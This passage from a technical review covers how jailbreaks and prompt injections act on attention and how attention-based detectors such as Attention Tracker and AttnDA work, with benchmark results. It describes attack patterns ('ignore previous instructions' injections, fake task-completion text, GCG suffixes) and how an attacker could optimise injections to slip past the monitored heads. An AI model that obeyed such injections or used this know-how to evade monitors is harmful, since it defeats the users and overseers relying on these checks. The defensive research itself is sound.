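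Hidden states provide further evidence for a shared mechanism. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery extracted a "jailbreak vector" from a single class of jailbreaks and found that it also made other classes with quite different wording less effective. They suggest that many jailbreaks make a prompt seem less harmful to the model. Reduced attention to the harmful request could cause this, but the vector doesn't show whether attention is involved.

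The attention rate is a research measurement and couldn't be used to detect attacks as it stands. To calculate it, a defender would have to know which words are the harmful request and run the model a second time without the rest. A defender who could already identify the harmful words would hardly need a detector.

### Sharpening attention on the prompt

Hu and colleagues therefore propose a defence that runs on every prompt. It is similar to the sharpening that Chen and colleagues used in guardrails, except that it applies to the chat model itself and keeps the total attention on the $n$ prompt tokens, $A$, unchanged:

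$$\alpha_i' = A\,\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is a token's attention score and $T$ is the number below 1 that divides it. As with a decoy sentence, sharpening shifts attention towards whichever text already has the higher score. If the prompt contains only a request with a score of 2 and a suffix with a score of 3, lowering $T$ from 1 to 0.4 reduces the request's share of the attention from 27% to 8%.

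Hu and colleagues see this as a second way for the defence to work. If attention concentrates on the request, the model may detect the harm and refuse. If it concentrates on the jailbreak text, the reply may stray from the request and be useless to the attacker. The second outcome would count as a success for the defence even though it contradicts the defence's name, and a drop in attack success wouldn't show which of the two had occurred.

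They tested the defences on jailbreaks that had all succeeded against the undefended models. Response quality is the share of 805 ordinary prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to that of text-davinci-003, an old OpenAI model:

| Defence | Jailbreaks that still succeed | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 83.2% |
| Attention sharpening | 51% | 80.7% |
| Token Highlighter | 48% | 82.9% |
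| SmoothLLM | 29% | 66.1% |

Sharpening stopped about half the attacks overall, with results from 72% on Gemma 2 9B to 25% on Mistral 7B. Token Highlighter was slightly better at both stopping attacks and preserving ordinary answers, but it needs an extra forward and backward pass through the model, whereas sharpening adds no computation at run time. SmoothLLM stopped far more attacks than either but did far more damage to ordinary answers. Hu and colleagues meant to tune SmoothLLM to the same attack success rate as their own method, but even the mildest setting they tried was much stricter, so its low quality score can't be compared directly with the others.

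They also ran GCG against models with the defence switched on, so that the search could adapt to it. Averaged over the four models, 42% of attacks succeeded without sharpening, 34% with $T=0.4$ and 23% with $T=0.2$. The defence helped most in models that were easier to attack. At the lowest setting, attack success fell from 63% to 11% in Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 11% to 9% in Llama 3.1 8B. That setting also noticeably worsens ordinary answers.

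### Signs of harm that survive the attack

If a jailbreak reduces the request's influence on the last tokens, the model may still have registered the harm somewhere else. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that the refusal direction remains strongly active in the middle layers during such attacks, and it traces the signal back to attention heads in earlier layers. The tracing relies on a simple identity. A head transforms the vector $x$ of an attended token with a fixed matrix $W$, and the amount this adds along the refusal direction $r$ is

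$$\langle Wx,\,r\rangle=\langle x,\,W^{\top}r\rangle$$

The right-hand side describes the head's effect on refusal in terms of its input instead of its output. A token's vector must point in the direction $W^{\top}r$ for this head to add to refusal. Adding up these directions over all heads in a layer gives a refusal direction for the layer below, and the procedure can start again from there.

Jailbreak templates suppress some of the attention heads involved, but other signals of harmful content persist, and a monitor could read them. Promptfoo's *Attention-Head Suppression Bypasses LLM Refusal* places the suppressed heads in the early layers and lists Llama 3 70B and two smaller Llama models among those tested. The persisting signals seem to conflict with the idea that a jailbroken model detects less harm. Both may be true if the signals remain in some heads and layers but no longer have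 enough influence at the point where the reply begins.

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write stories about 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts, such as honesty and deception, with 1,000 stories for each side of a pair. For each pair, they subtracted the average hidden state over one set of stories from the average over the other. The resulting vector can be used to measure how strongly a concept is present in any hidden state. They then generated an adversarial suffix with a faster variant of GCG and compared the hidden state at the last special token before the reply with and without the suffix.

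The suffixes consistently moved this token's hidden state towards concepts such as "harmful-content generation" and "secret disclosure". In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling requests written in cipher, which is a fair description of a harmful request followed by gibberish. With over a thousand concepts to choose from, some of the largest shifts will look meaningful by chance, but the researchers also tested whether they matter. They pushed the hidden states back in the opposite direction by half their typical length and scored how harmful the answers were on a scale from 0 to 1:

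| Model | No change | Random direction | Away from the harmful concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.377 | 0.079 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.340 | 0.332 | 0.201 |

In Qwen3-8B, a random push of the same size removed more than a quarter of the harm, so some of these attacks fail even when the push is random. A push in the targeted direction removed far more. In Llama, the random push did almost nothing, while the targeted one cut the harm by about 40%. The models refused at most 0.6% of harmless prompts under this treatment, so it didn't cause widespread refusals. But a model can comply and still answer badly, so refusal rates alone don't show that such a large push is safe for everyday use.

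These shifts are present before the model writes its first word, so a detector could look for them at the tokens that a suffix hijacks, without reading any attention weights.

### Other models and other positions

Most of the evidence about hijacking comes from small models and a single family of attacks. Ben-Tov and colleagues ran their most detailed experiments on a model with about 2 billion parameters. Promptfoo also lists the effect for Qwen 2.5 32B, a larger model but still much smaller than the leading commercial systems. Researchers can't easily repeat the work on those systems because blocking attention or computing a dominance score requires access to the model's internals.

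GCG doesn't work on every model. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that it was ineffective against both models in the study, so the study used readable suffixes that describe the request as satire or fiction instead. A few tokens in those suffixes strongly affected whether the model refused. The influence of GCG suffixes is similarly concentrated, but the study examined features in the hidden states and didn't test whether the suffixes dominate attention.

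The position of the adversarial text may matter even more to a detector. A suffix sits right next to the final template tokens, and much of the evidence above concerns attention from those tokens in the middle and later layers. Promptfoo's *Token Position Jailbreak*, an entry on the attack study *Beyond Suffixes* (2026), warns that adversarial text placed before the request can succeed while receiving little attention in the deeper layers. It advises defenders to check the refusal direction as well, because a monitor that only detects when one stretch of text dominates attention in the late layers could miss such an attack.

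## Attention Tracker, an alarm for injected instructions

Injected instructions are easier to monitor than jailbreaks because the positions of the application's own instruction tokens are known. The application can measure how much attention those tokens receive before the model generates any text. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) uses this measurement to detect injected instructions.

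### The distraction effect

In one of their examples, the application asks the model to correct the grammar of a text. The attacker's version of the text contains a false statement that the grammar correction is complete, a command to ignore previous instructions, and a new task, which is to decide whether a message is spam. To find out which instruction the model attends to, the researchers looked at the last token of the prompt. For each head $h$ in each layer $l$, they added up the weights $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ that this token gives to the tokens $i$ of the original instruction $I$:

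$$\text{Attn}^{l,h}(I)=\sum_{i\in I}\alpha_i^{l,h}$$

Some heads in Llama 3 8B gave the original instruction a large share of their attention when the data was harmless, but shifted much of it to the injected instruction when the data was attacked. Hung and colleagues call this the *distraction effect*, and the heads that show it most clearly *important heads*. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) had already reported that trigger words captured attention in BERT models with a planted backdoor, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

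The effect was stronger for attacks that succeeded more often. When Hung and colleagues added up the attention to the original instruction over all heads, the total was lower for these attacks. The simplest attack adds the new instruction to the data. Others put text before it, such as a line break to suggest a change of context, a command to ignore what came before, or a fake answer that makes the original task look finished. A combined attack uses all of these.

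"Attention Tracker" proposes that this shift explains why models obey injected instructions, but its evidence is correlational. The combined attack also inserts more text than the simpler ones, so harmless additions of the same length would have made a useful control. Stronger evidence comes from changing attention and observing what the model does, as Ben-Tov and colleagues did when they hid adversarial suffixes from the final template tokens.

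### From thirty sentences to an alarm

Attention Tracker needs only a small amount of artificial data to prepare it for a new model. The procedure has five steps:

1. *Create examples.* GPT-4 writes 30 random sentences, which serve as harmless data. A copy of each sentence gets a simple attack at the end, a command to ignore the previous instruction and say some random word. The trusted instruction is also a command to say a word.
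2. *Measure every head.* The model reads all the examples. For each head, software calculates the mean and standard deviation of the attention on the instruction, both for harmless data ($\mu_N$ and $\sigma_N$) and for attacked data ($\mu_A$ and $\sigma_A$).
3. *Select the important heads.* A head qualifies if its harmless mean, lowered by $k$ standard deviations, is still above its attacked mean, raised by $k$ standard deviations. The default is $k=4$.
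4. *Score a new input.* The focus score is the average attention that the selected heads, $H_i$, give to the trusted instruction.
5. *Compare the score with a threshold $t$.* If the score is lower than $t$, the application rejects the input.

As formulas, the selection rule and the focus score are

$$\mu_N-k\sigma_N>\mu_A+k\sigma_A,\qquad FS=\frac{1}{|H_i|}\sum_{(l,h)\in H_i}\text{Attn}^{l,h}(I)$$

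The first three steps happen once per model. The fourth uses attention weights that the model already computes as it reads the prompt, so Hung and colleagues call the overhead of detection negligible, although the software must keep those weights in memory long enough to read them. The method requires access to the model's internals, so only the developer can use it on a closed commercial model, unless the developer publishes focus scores.

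Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, rewrite the selection rule in a form that shows how strict it is:

$$\frac{\mu_N-\mu_A}{\sigma_N+\sigma_A}>k$$

With $k=4$, the gap between the means must be more than four times the sum of the standard deviations, so a threshold can be at least four standard deviations from each mean. If a head's scores for each kind of input followed a bell curve, fewer than 1 in 30,000 inputs of either kind would fall on the wrong side. For any distribution, the share can't exceed 1 in 17.

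These guarantees apply only to inputs like the examples. The 30 examples are isolated sentences with the same kind of instruction and the same attack, so the standard deviations are probably smaller than they would be for real emails and web pages. The attacked version is also always longer, because it is the harmless sentence plus the attack. A head that attends less to the instruction whenever the data is longer could therefore be mistaken for one that responds to attacks. The sentences vary somewhat in length, but this probably reduces the risk only a little.

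### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a model has only four heads, with these results on the artificial examples:

| Head | Attention on instruction, harmless data (standard deviation) | Attention on instruction, attacked data (standard deviation) | Gap divided by sum of deviations | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 (0.03) | 0.20 (0.04) | 5.7 | Yes |
| B | 0.70 (0.08) | 0.30 (0.07) | 2.7 | No |
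| C | 0.30 (0.01) | 0.18 (0.01) | 6.0 | Yes |
| D | 0.10 (0.01) | 0.30 (0.01) | −10.0 | No |

Heads A and B both have a gap of 0.40, but B fails because its scores vary too much from one input to the next. Head C qualifies with a gap of only 0.12 because its scores hardly vary. Head D separates the two kinds of data best, but its attention on the instruction rises during an attack instead of falling. The rule discards such heads, and Kawasaki and Lee point out that this throws away usable evidence.

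The focus score is the average of heads A and C. With a threshold of 0.30, three new inputs might turn out like this:

| Input | Head A | Head C | Focus score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short harmless email | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.42 | No |
| Email with an injection | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Long harmless newsletter | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.28 | Yes |

The newsletter causes a false alarm because its length draws some attention away from the instruction. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would prevent the false alarm and still catch the injection. But the developer could know this only by testing the detector on newsletters, and the five steps don't include a way to choose the threshold.

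The example also shows a weakness of plain averaging. Head C separates attacks from harmless data slightly better than head A does, but head A's attention varies over a range more than three times as wide, so head A mostly determines the score.

Hung and colleagues call their method "training-free", which is accurate in the sense that no network has to learn new parameters. Kawasaki and Lee object that it relies on a training set, the labelled examples that determine which heads to use. An operator also has to set a threshold, most naturally with labelled examples from the application.

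### What the public code measures

Kawasaki and Lee also noticed that the published code doesn't calculate the attention on the instruction in the way the paper describes. For each head, it divides the instruction's share by the combined share of the instruction and the data $D$:

$$FS^{l,h}=\frac{\text{Attn}^{l,h}(I)}{\text{Attn}^{l,h}(I)+\text{Attn}^{l,h}(D)}$$

This measure is better than the one in the paper because it leaves out the start token and the other structural tokens, so a stronger sink on the start token doesn't necessarily change it. Anyone who implemented the detector from the paper alone would get a version more sensitive to sinks.

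The ratio would stay the same if an injection lowered the attention on the instruction and on the data by the same factor and shifted the difference to structural tokens, so the detector would miss it. An ordinary injection is unlikely to do this, because it has to draw attention to the data for the model to follow it.

The code also misplaced the boundaries between the instruction and the data for some models, so it counted some tokens on the wrong side. Kawasaki and Lee fixed this bug before running their own tests.

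### Results on short texts

Hung and colleagues tested the tracker on five open chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2, Phi-3-mini, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They used two public collections of attacks. They took 2,000 test inputs from Open-Prompt-Injection, which combines ordinary language tasks, such as spam detection and grammar correction, with injected instructions to do a different task. The other, from the company deepset, consists of separate harmless and malicious texts.

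They compared the tracker with four other detectors. Prompt-Guard, from Meta, and a detector from the company Protect AI are small classifiers trained on large numbers of injections. A third method simply asks the chat model whether a text is safe to process, in a prompt that tells it to play the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Known-answer detection asks the model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text that follows. If the word doesn't appear in the reply, something in the text has probably taken over. The table shows AUROC, with a range where the result depends on the chat model:

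| Detector | Open-Prompt-Injection | deepset |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.99–1.00 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Prompt-Guard | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Protect AI | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Known-answer detection | 0.27–0.99 | 0.45–0.70 |
| Asking the model | 0.52–0.75 | 0.49–0.92 |

The tracker's scores were both high and consistent. Each trained classifier did well on one collection and much worse on the other. Asking the model worked best with the larger models, whereas the tracker did just as well with Qwen2, the smallest of the five. Known-answer detection was almost perfect with Mistral on Open-Prompt-Injection, but far worse than guessing with Gemma 2.

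The texts in the deepset collection come without a trusted instruction, so Hung and colleagues supplied "Say xxxxxx", which closely resembles the instruction they had used to select the heads. They later tried 14 different instructions with Qwen2, including a request for a joke and the statement that today is Tuesday. The detector still worked, with AUROCs from 0.893 to 0.979, but "Say xxxxxx" had the highest value, so the headline figure for Qwen2 comes from the most favourable instruction.

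The deepset test set is also small, with 116 texts according to Kawasaki and Lee. Some of these are attacks, so a single false alarm on the rest means a false-positive rate of at least about 0.9%. A test this small can't show whether a detector's false-positive rate is low enough for an application that processes thousands of harmless emails a day.

Kawasaki and Lee repeated the deepset test with their corrected code. When they selected heads using the same kind of artificial sentences, they obtained an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 for four of the models, which agrees with the original results. Llama 3 8B reached only 0.92, compared with 0.99 in the original paper. Its AUROC rose to 0.98 when they selected heads using deepset's own training texts instead, so the artificial sentences didn't lead to the best choice of heads for at least this model.

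### Three heads out of a thousand

Hung and colleagues also varied $k$ to see how many heads the detector needs. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers, so the percentages they report for the deepset texts correspond to roughly these numbers:

| Selection | Share of heads | Number of heads | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 100% | 1,024 | 0.821 |
| $k=0$ | 83.5% | 855 | 0.824 |
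| $k=1$ | 42.8% | 440 | 0.825 |
| $k=2$ | 10.4% | 105 | 0.906 |
| $k=3$ | 2.1% | 20 | 0.985 |
| $k=4$ | 0.3% | 3 | 0.986 |
| $k=5$ | 0.1% | 1 | 0.869 |

With $k=0$, a head qualifies if its average attention on the instruction is lower for attacked sentences than for harmless ones, and 83.5% of the heads did. We would expect such a broad decline when any text is added to the data. The decline is somewhat useful for detecting attacks, with an AUROC of 0.82, but selecting the right few heads makes the detector much better.

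By default, the alarm uses three heads. Twenty heads do equally well, and a developer might prefer them because an average of twenty is less sensitive to one head behaving oddly on an unfamiliar kind of text. With a single head, the score drops to 0.87, so even the head that best separates the artificial sentences isn't a very good detector by itself on other data.

Some of the important heads are in the first few layers, where a token's vector has taken up little information from the rest of the prompt. These heads respond largely to individual words and their positions, so they could react to the wording of an "ignore previous instructions" attack whether or not the model goes on to obey it. Heads in the middle layers are more plausible indicators of what the model will do. Hung and colleagues don't report separate results for early and middle heads, which would have been a simple way to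 check this.

### Whether the same heads work everywhere

The paper claims that a head which shows the distraction effect on one dataset will also show it on others. If so, a developer can select the heads once, on thirty artificial sentences, and use them in any application.

Hung and colleagues compared how much each attention head's score dropped in Qwen2 on deepset, Open-Prompt-Injection and the artificial sentences. The size of the drop varied, but the same heads had the largest drops in all three sets. This makes it reasonable to use those heads on similar material. However, all three sets consist of short, self-contained texts, so the comparison doesn't cover the data that an email assistant or a web browsing agent would process. Kawasaki and Lee found that heads selected on the artificial sentences did little better than chance on one benchmark of agents that use tools.

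Attention Tracker also performs worse on newer models, though less dramatically. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) used artificial "ignore" attacks to select attention heads in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They then compared 2,000 injections per model with 1,000 harmless inputs in the same format, a trusted task followed by a labelled block of external content. The AUROC was 0.79 for Qwen and 0.71 for Gemma.

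These figures don't prove that the heads failed to transfer, because more than half of the injections in each set had no effect on the model's behaviour, and the tracker was much better at recognising those that did. Gupta and Tembey also made the set harder by replacing some failed attacks with improved versions that succeeded. If the focus score reflects how strongly an injection influences the model, as the original comparison of attack strengths suggests, the tracker should miss many injections that the model ignores. An evaluation that counts every injection as an attack will count those misses as errors.

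### Longer data and a moving threshold

Hung and colleagues also claim that the length of the data hardly affects the focus score. They gave Llama 3 8B one instruction with data of various lengths, with and without an attack. The score fell as the data grew, but they considered the rate of decline negligible compared with the increase in length.

That is the wrong comparison for a detector with a fixed threshold. What matters is whether a long harmless text can bring the score down to the level of a short attacked one. Consider a single head and the ratio from the public code. If the tokens of the data keep the same average exponential score as their number grows from $n_0$ to $n$, an initial focus score $f_0$ changes to

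$$f(n)=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{n}{n_0}\cdot\dfrac{1-f_0}{f_0}}$$

A score of 0.80 with 100 tokens of data falls to 0.50 with 400 tokens and 0.29 with 1,000. A threshold of 0.50 would reject every harmless text longer than 400 tokens. The score can cross the threshold even if it falls by less than half while the length quadruples, so such a slow decline does not show that the detector is robust.

Dilution is weaker in real heads than this formula implies, as it was in the guardrails that Chen and colleagues examined. But even a threefold drop, the smallest they found, would lower a score of 0.80 to well below 0.50.

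Later work with the tracker supports this. *AttnTrace* (2025), which presents a method for tracing a model's answer to the passages responsible for it, notes that the tracker's best threshold changes with the length of the context. To compare the tracker with their own method, the researchers therefore used the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on validation examples. They also applied the tracker to separate chunks of the context and flagged the whole context if any chunk had a low focus score. Chunking keeps each input short, but it gives the detector many chances to raise a false alarm, as it does with guardrails.

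*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on job applications, code changes, email threads and papers for peer review, ranging from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The tracker's false-positive rate on these documents was between 23% and 43%. Most earlier benchmarks used texts of tens to a few hundred tokens, which helps explain why the problem didn't show up in the original results.

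A developer could set a separate threshold for each range of text lengths, or adjust each score for what is normal at that length. Either change would remove some false alarms, but if harmless and attacked texts of the same length have overlapping scores, the detector has too little information for any threshold to separate them.

### Optimised injections in emails

The attacks in the original study follow fixed patterns that people wrote by hand. A determined attacker can instead let software revise an injection repeatedly until the model obeys it. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google DeepMind team tested the tracker against two types of optimised injections in emails. The model was Gemma 2 9B, for which Hung and colleagues had reported an AUROC of 0.99 on both of their benchmarks. The table calls the attack types A and B:

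| False-positive rate | Type A detected | Type B detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 66% | 0% |
| 10% | 87% | 69% |

At the stricter threshold, the tracker caught two thirds of type A attacks and missed every type B attack. At the more sensitive threshold, it caught most attacks of both types but also flagged one in ten harmless inputs, which would make it hard to use in an ordinary email assistant.

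None of the type B attacks had a focus score below the strict threshold, but 69% scored below the sensitive one. That 69% therefore fell in the narrow band between the two thresholds, along with about 9% of the harmless inputs. The attacks do seem to reduce attention on the user's instruction, but no further than some harmless emails do. As a result, a small change in the threshold determines whether the detector catches most of these attacks or none of them.

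These four detection rates also limit what the AUROC could have been. The curve of true positives against false positives can never fall as the false-positive rate rises. In the best case for type B, the detection rate is 69% as soon as the false-positive rate exceeds 1.4%, and 100% as soon as it exceeds 10%. In the worst case, it stays at zero until 10% and at 69% from there on. The area under the curve therefore satisfies

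$$0.90\times0.69\;\le\;\text{AUROC}_B\;\le\;0.086\times0.69+0.90\times1$$

which gives a range from 0.62 to 0.96. The same calculation for type A gives a range from 0.84 to 0.98. Even the upper limits are below the 0.99 that the tracker achieved with this model on simpler attacks, though for type A the difference could be slight.

For type B, an AUROC as high as 0.96 would thus be compatible with catching nothing at a false-positive rate of 1.4%.

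An attacker could probably do better still. Gemma 2 is an open model, so anyone can compute the focus score and use it to search for injections that the model follows while the important heads stay on the user's instruction. This constraint may be fairly easy to meet, since it involves only a few heads. The injections might lose some of their effect if those heads are closely involved in following instructions, but the original correlation doesn't show how closely involved they are.

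*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* also raises the idea of an "instruction pointer". In a computer's processor, this is a register that holds the address of the next instruction, which shows which part of a program is running. A transformer has no such register, but if its hidden states or attention heads reliably indicated which text the model is currently treating as its instruction, a monitor could check whether that text came from the user or from an email.

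The focus score is at best a rough substitute for such a pointer. It can show that attention has moved away from the user's instruction, but not which words in the email attracted it or whether those words contain a command.

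## The same alarm in agents that use tools

Hung and colleagues tested their detector, Attention Tracker, on short, self-contained texts. An agent, a language model that can call tools such as a calendar search or a bank transfer, works from longer, messier prompts. An attacker also has more to gain from hijacking an agent, because an injected instruction can lead to a payment or a deleted file instead of a misleading summary. Kawasaki and Lee ran what they describe as the first evaluation of Attention Tracker in a realistic agent setting.

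### What an agent's prompt contains

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks a health assistant whether a dentist has good reviews. The model calls a review tool, and software runs the tool and appends the result to the prompt. The result is a record with a reviewer's name, a rating of 4 and the text of the review. The attacker controls only the text and has filled it with a request to book an appointment. The model then processes the whole prompt again and either answers the user or calls another tool. The attack succeeds if the model calls the booking tool.

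Longer tasks repeat this cycle many times. Tasks in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) need up to 18 tool calls, with as many as 7,000 tokens of data and another 4,000 tokens of tool descriptions. Much of the data consists of field names, dates and similar details, with text from an outsider somewhere among them.

Kawasaki and Lee measured attention when the model processes the tool result containing the injection. Their prompt contained only the user's task, which they treated as the instruction, and the tool result, which they treated as data. A deployed agent's prompt would also include standing instructions, tool descriptions and a record of earlier calls, so detection could be harder.

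### Three collections of attacks

AgentDojo simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It puts the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly write, such as a web page that the agent visits, and then checks whether the attacker achieved their goal. The first version combined 97 user tasks with various attacker goals to make 629 test cases. In its most effective attack, the injected text is written as a message from the user asking for something else to be done before the original task. Kawasaki and Lee took 51 samples from only the banking and Slack suites because their GPU memory was limited. A later version of AgentDojo has 249 combinations of user task and attacker goal in those two suites, according to *SecOPD* (2026).

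InjecAgent is simpler. It pairs each of 17 user requests with each of 62 malicious commands, such as an order to unlock the user's front door, and presents each pair as a single step with a tool result written in advance. Kawasaki and Lee left out one user request, which gave them 992 attacks but only 16 harmless inputs.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) collects attacks from a public contest in which 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant. Participants knew how the defences worked and could try as often as they liked, and they produced 208,095 different attacks. Many don't look like attacks. One successful email, signed "Nate", pleads for a forgotten confirmation message and offers pizza and beer as thanks. The contest collected no harmless emails, so Kawasaki and Lee had GPT-4o-mini delete the injection from each of 272 attacks and used the remaining text as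 the harmless set.

### Where the tracker fails

Kawasaki and Lee used the same five models as the original study. They first selected heads on the artificial sentences, as Hung and colleagues had done, and then on training examples from each benchmark. The table shows the tracker's AUROC:

| Benchmark | Heads from artificial sentences, average | Range over the five models | Heads from the benchmark itself, average |
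|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.92–0.99 | 0.98 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.82–0.93 | 0.93 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.63–0.76 | 0.95 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.62 |

On InjecAgent, the tracker's main problem was that it was using the wrong attention heads, since better examples for choosing them raised its score from 0.72 to 0.95. Better examples hardly helped on AgentDojo.

The AgentDojo scores are very uncertain. If all 51 samples were test samples and half of them were attacks, a detector that guessed would get an AUROC between 0.34 and 0.66 in 95% of tests. The real range is wider because Kawasaki and Lee reserved some samples for training. Four of the five models scored between 0.39 and 0.59, which is compatible with either guessing or a weak ability to detect attacks. Only Gemma 2, at 0.83, seems to have done clearly better than guessing.

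The other two agent benchmarks also have weaknesses. InjecAgent has so few harmless inputs that a single one can change the AUROC by 0.06 or more. In LLMail-Inject, the harmless version of an email is the attack with some text removed, so it is nearly always shorter. The focus score tends to fall as the data gets longer, so part of the 0.89 may reflect length rather than the injection.

Length probably also explains part of the failure on AgentDojo. When Kawasaki and Lee plotted Llama 3 8B's focus scores against input length, AgentDojo's inputs were much longer than deepset's, and the scores of harmless and attacked inputs largely overlapped. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the exponentials in the softmax formula add up to 10 for the instruction, 2 for a short text and 6 for an injection. With the ratio from the public code, the injection lowers the focus score from 10/12 (0.83)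 to 10/18 (0.56). In a long tool result whose harmless part adds up to 30, the same injection lowers the score only from 0.25 to 0.22. A somewhat longer harmless result, with a sum of 40, would score 0.20 and so seem more suspicious than the result containing the injection.

This can't be the full explanation, because the injection isn't always a small part of the data. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that in the Slack suite, attackers control a significant fraction of what the tools return.

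A second problem is that attention doesn't always move the way the tracker assumes. Kawasaki and Lee examined all 336 heads of Qwen2 1.5B, and in 41.7% of them the instruction's share of attention rose when AgentDojo data contained an attack. The tracker's selection rule discards all of these heads. AgentDojo's most effective attack might cause some of the increase, since it mentions the user's original task.

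The figure of 41.7% probably overstates the problem, because a head that doesn't react to attacks will still show a small rise or fall by chance. When Kawasaki and Lee repeatedly resampled their training examples, about a quarter of the heads did not reliably keep the same direction. They also did this analysis only for Qwen2, on which the tracker had its lowest AgentDojo score.

### A weighted sum over all heads

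Kawasaki and Lee propose an alternative called AttnDA, which uses every head and gives each its own weight. The weights come from Fisher's linear discriminant, a statistical method from 1936 that looks for the weighted sum that best separates two groups. With the same means and standard deviations as in the tracker's selection rule, AttnDA's suspicion score $g$ is

$$g=\sum_{l,h}w_{l,h}\,FS^{l,h},\qquad w_{l,h}=\frac{\mu_A^{l,h}-\mu_N^{l,h}}{(1-\varepsilon)\left[(\sigma_N^{l,h})^2+(\sigma_A^{l,h})^2\right]+\varepsilon}$$

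A head has a large weight if its average score changes a lot under attack and its scores vary little between inputs. The weight is negative if attention to the instruction falls under attack and positive if it rises. The constant $\varepsilon$ prevents the weight from becoming enormous when a head's scores barely vary.

Here are the weights for the four invented heads in the earlier example, with $\varepsilon$ set to 0:

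| Head | Change under attack | Weight in the tracker's average | Weight in AttnDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.40 | 0.5 | −160 |
| B | −0.40 | 0 | −35 |
| C | −0.12 | 0.5 | −600 |
| D | +0.20 | 0 | 1,000 |

The signs differ because a low focus score indicates an attack in the tracker, while a high score indicates one in AttnDA. AttnDA gives the largest weight to head D, which the tracker ignores, and head A no longer dominates head C.

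The formula assumes that heads vary independently. Fisher's method can also account for how each pair of heads varies together, but Qwen2 has 56,280 pairs, far too many to estimate from a few dozen examples. Kawasaki and Lee tried several versions on Qwen2 with AgentDojo as training data. A version that included pairs within the same layer had an AUROC of 0.98 on AgentDojo but 0.26 on InjecAgent, which is much worse than guessing. AttnDA, which ignores all pairs, had an AUROC of 0.88 on AgentDojo and 0.84 on InjecAgent.

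### Training on one benchmark and testing on another

The first five rows below show the average AUROC on AgentDojo after training on different sources. The last row shows the average AUROC across all 12 ways to train on one of the four benchmarks and test on another. The third detector is a logistic regression on the model's hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

| Training data | Tracker | AttnDA | Hidden-state classifier |
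|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| deepset | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| InjecAgent | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Artificial sentences | 0.57 | 0.62 | – |
| All 12 transfers | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

AttnDA's 0.94 shows that the attention weights contain a usable signal on AgentDojo, which the tracker's rule misses. The 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 1.00, so small samples alone are unlikely to explain the gap to 0.62. But the training and test samples come from the same two simulated environments, so the result doesn't show that AttnDA would work with an unfamiliar tool.

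It is also unclear why AttnDA does so much better. It adds the heads whose attention to the instruction rises, includes many weaker heads and weights each head by its reliability, but no experiment tests these changes separately. In Qwen2, the heads with positive weights account for 27% of the total squared weight on AgentDojo and at most 4% on the other datasets, so they probably contribute. Most of the weight still belongs to heads that fit the tracker's assumption.

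The advantage across benchmarks is much less certain. AttnDA beat the tracker in nine of the 12 comparisons and tied it in one. Kawasaki and Lee calculated intervals for the three transfers from AgentDojo to other benchmarks, and each interval included the tracker's score. The intervals leave out the uncertainty from training on so few examples. AttnDA can also be worse than the tracker on shorter texts. When both methods were trained and tested on the same benchmark, the tracker scored 0.98 to AttnDA's 0.92 on deepset, and 0.93 to 0.89 on LLMail-Inject.

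HiddenLayer, a security company, sponsored the research, so the comparison between the old method and the new one is worth checking carefully. But Kawasaki and Lee report both the overlapping intervals and the cases where AttnDA loses. The small samples are a more serious concern than the sponsorship.

AttnDA also transfers unevenly between datasets. It does poorly on AgentDojo after training elsewhere, but after training on AgentDojo it reaches 0.86 on deepset, 0.82 on InjecAgent and 0.81 on LLMail-Inject. The weights it learns in Qwen2 may explain this. The cosine of the angle between two sets of weights is 1 if they have the same proportions and 0 if they are unrelated. AgentDojo's weights had a cosine of only 0.06 to 0.17 with those from any other source, compared with 0.80 between two resamples of AgentDojo. On deepset and LLMail-Inject, attacks reduce attention to the instruction in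 nearly every head, so many different weightings can detect them. On AgentDojo, the effect differs between heads, so a detector needs weights that match the pattern.

Kawasaki and Lee therefore recommend including agent data in the training set. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes a practical way to obtain it. Benchmarks such as AgentDojo list the correct tool calls for each task, so software can run those calls without a language model, once in a clean environment and once with injections. If the two outputs differ, the second contains an injection. With three attack templates, this method produced 585 harmless and 432 attacked outputs from AgentDojo, about 20 times as many samples as Kawasaki and Lee had.

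### Other detectors have the same difficulty

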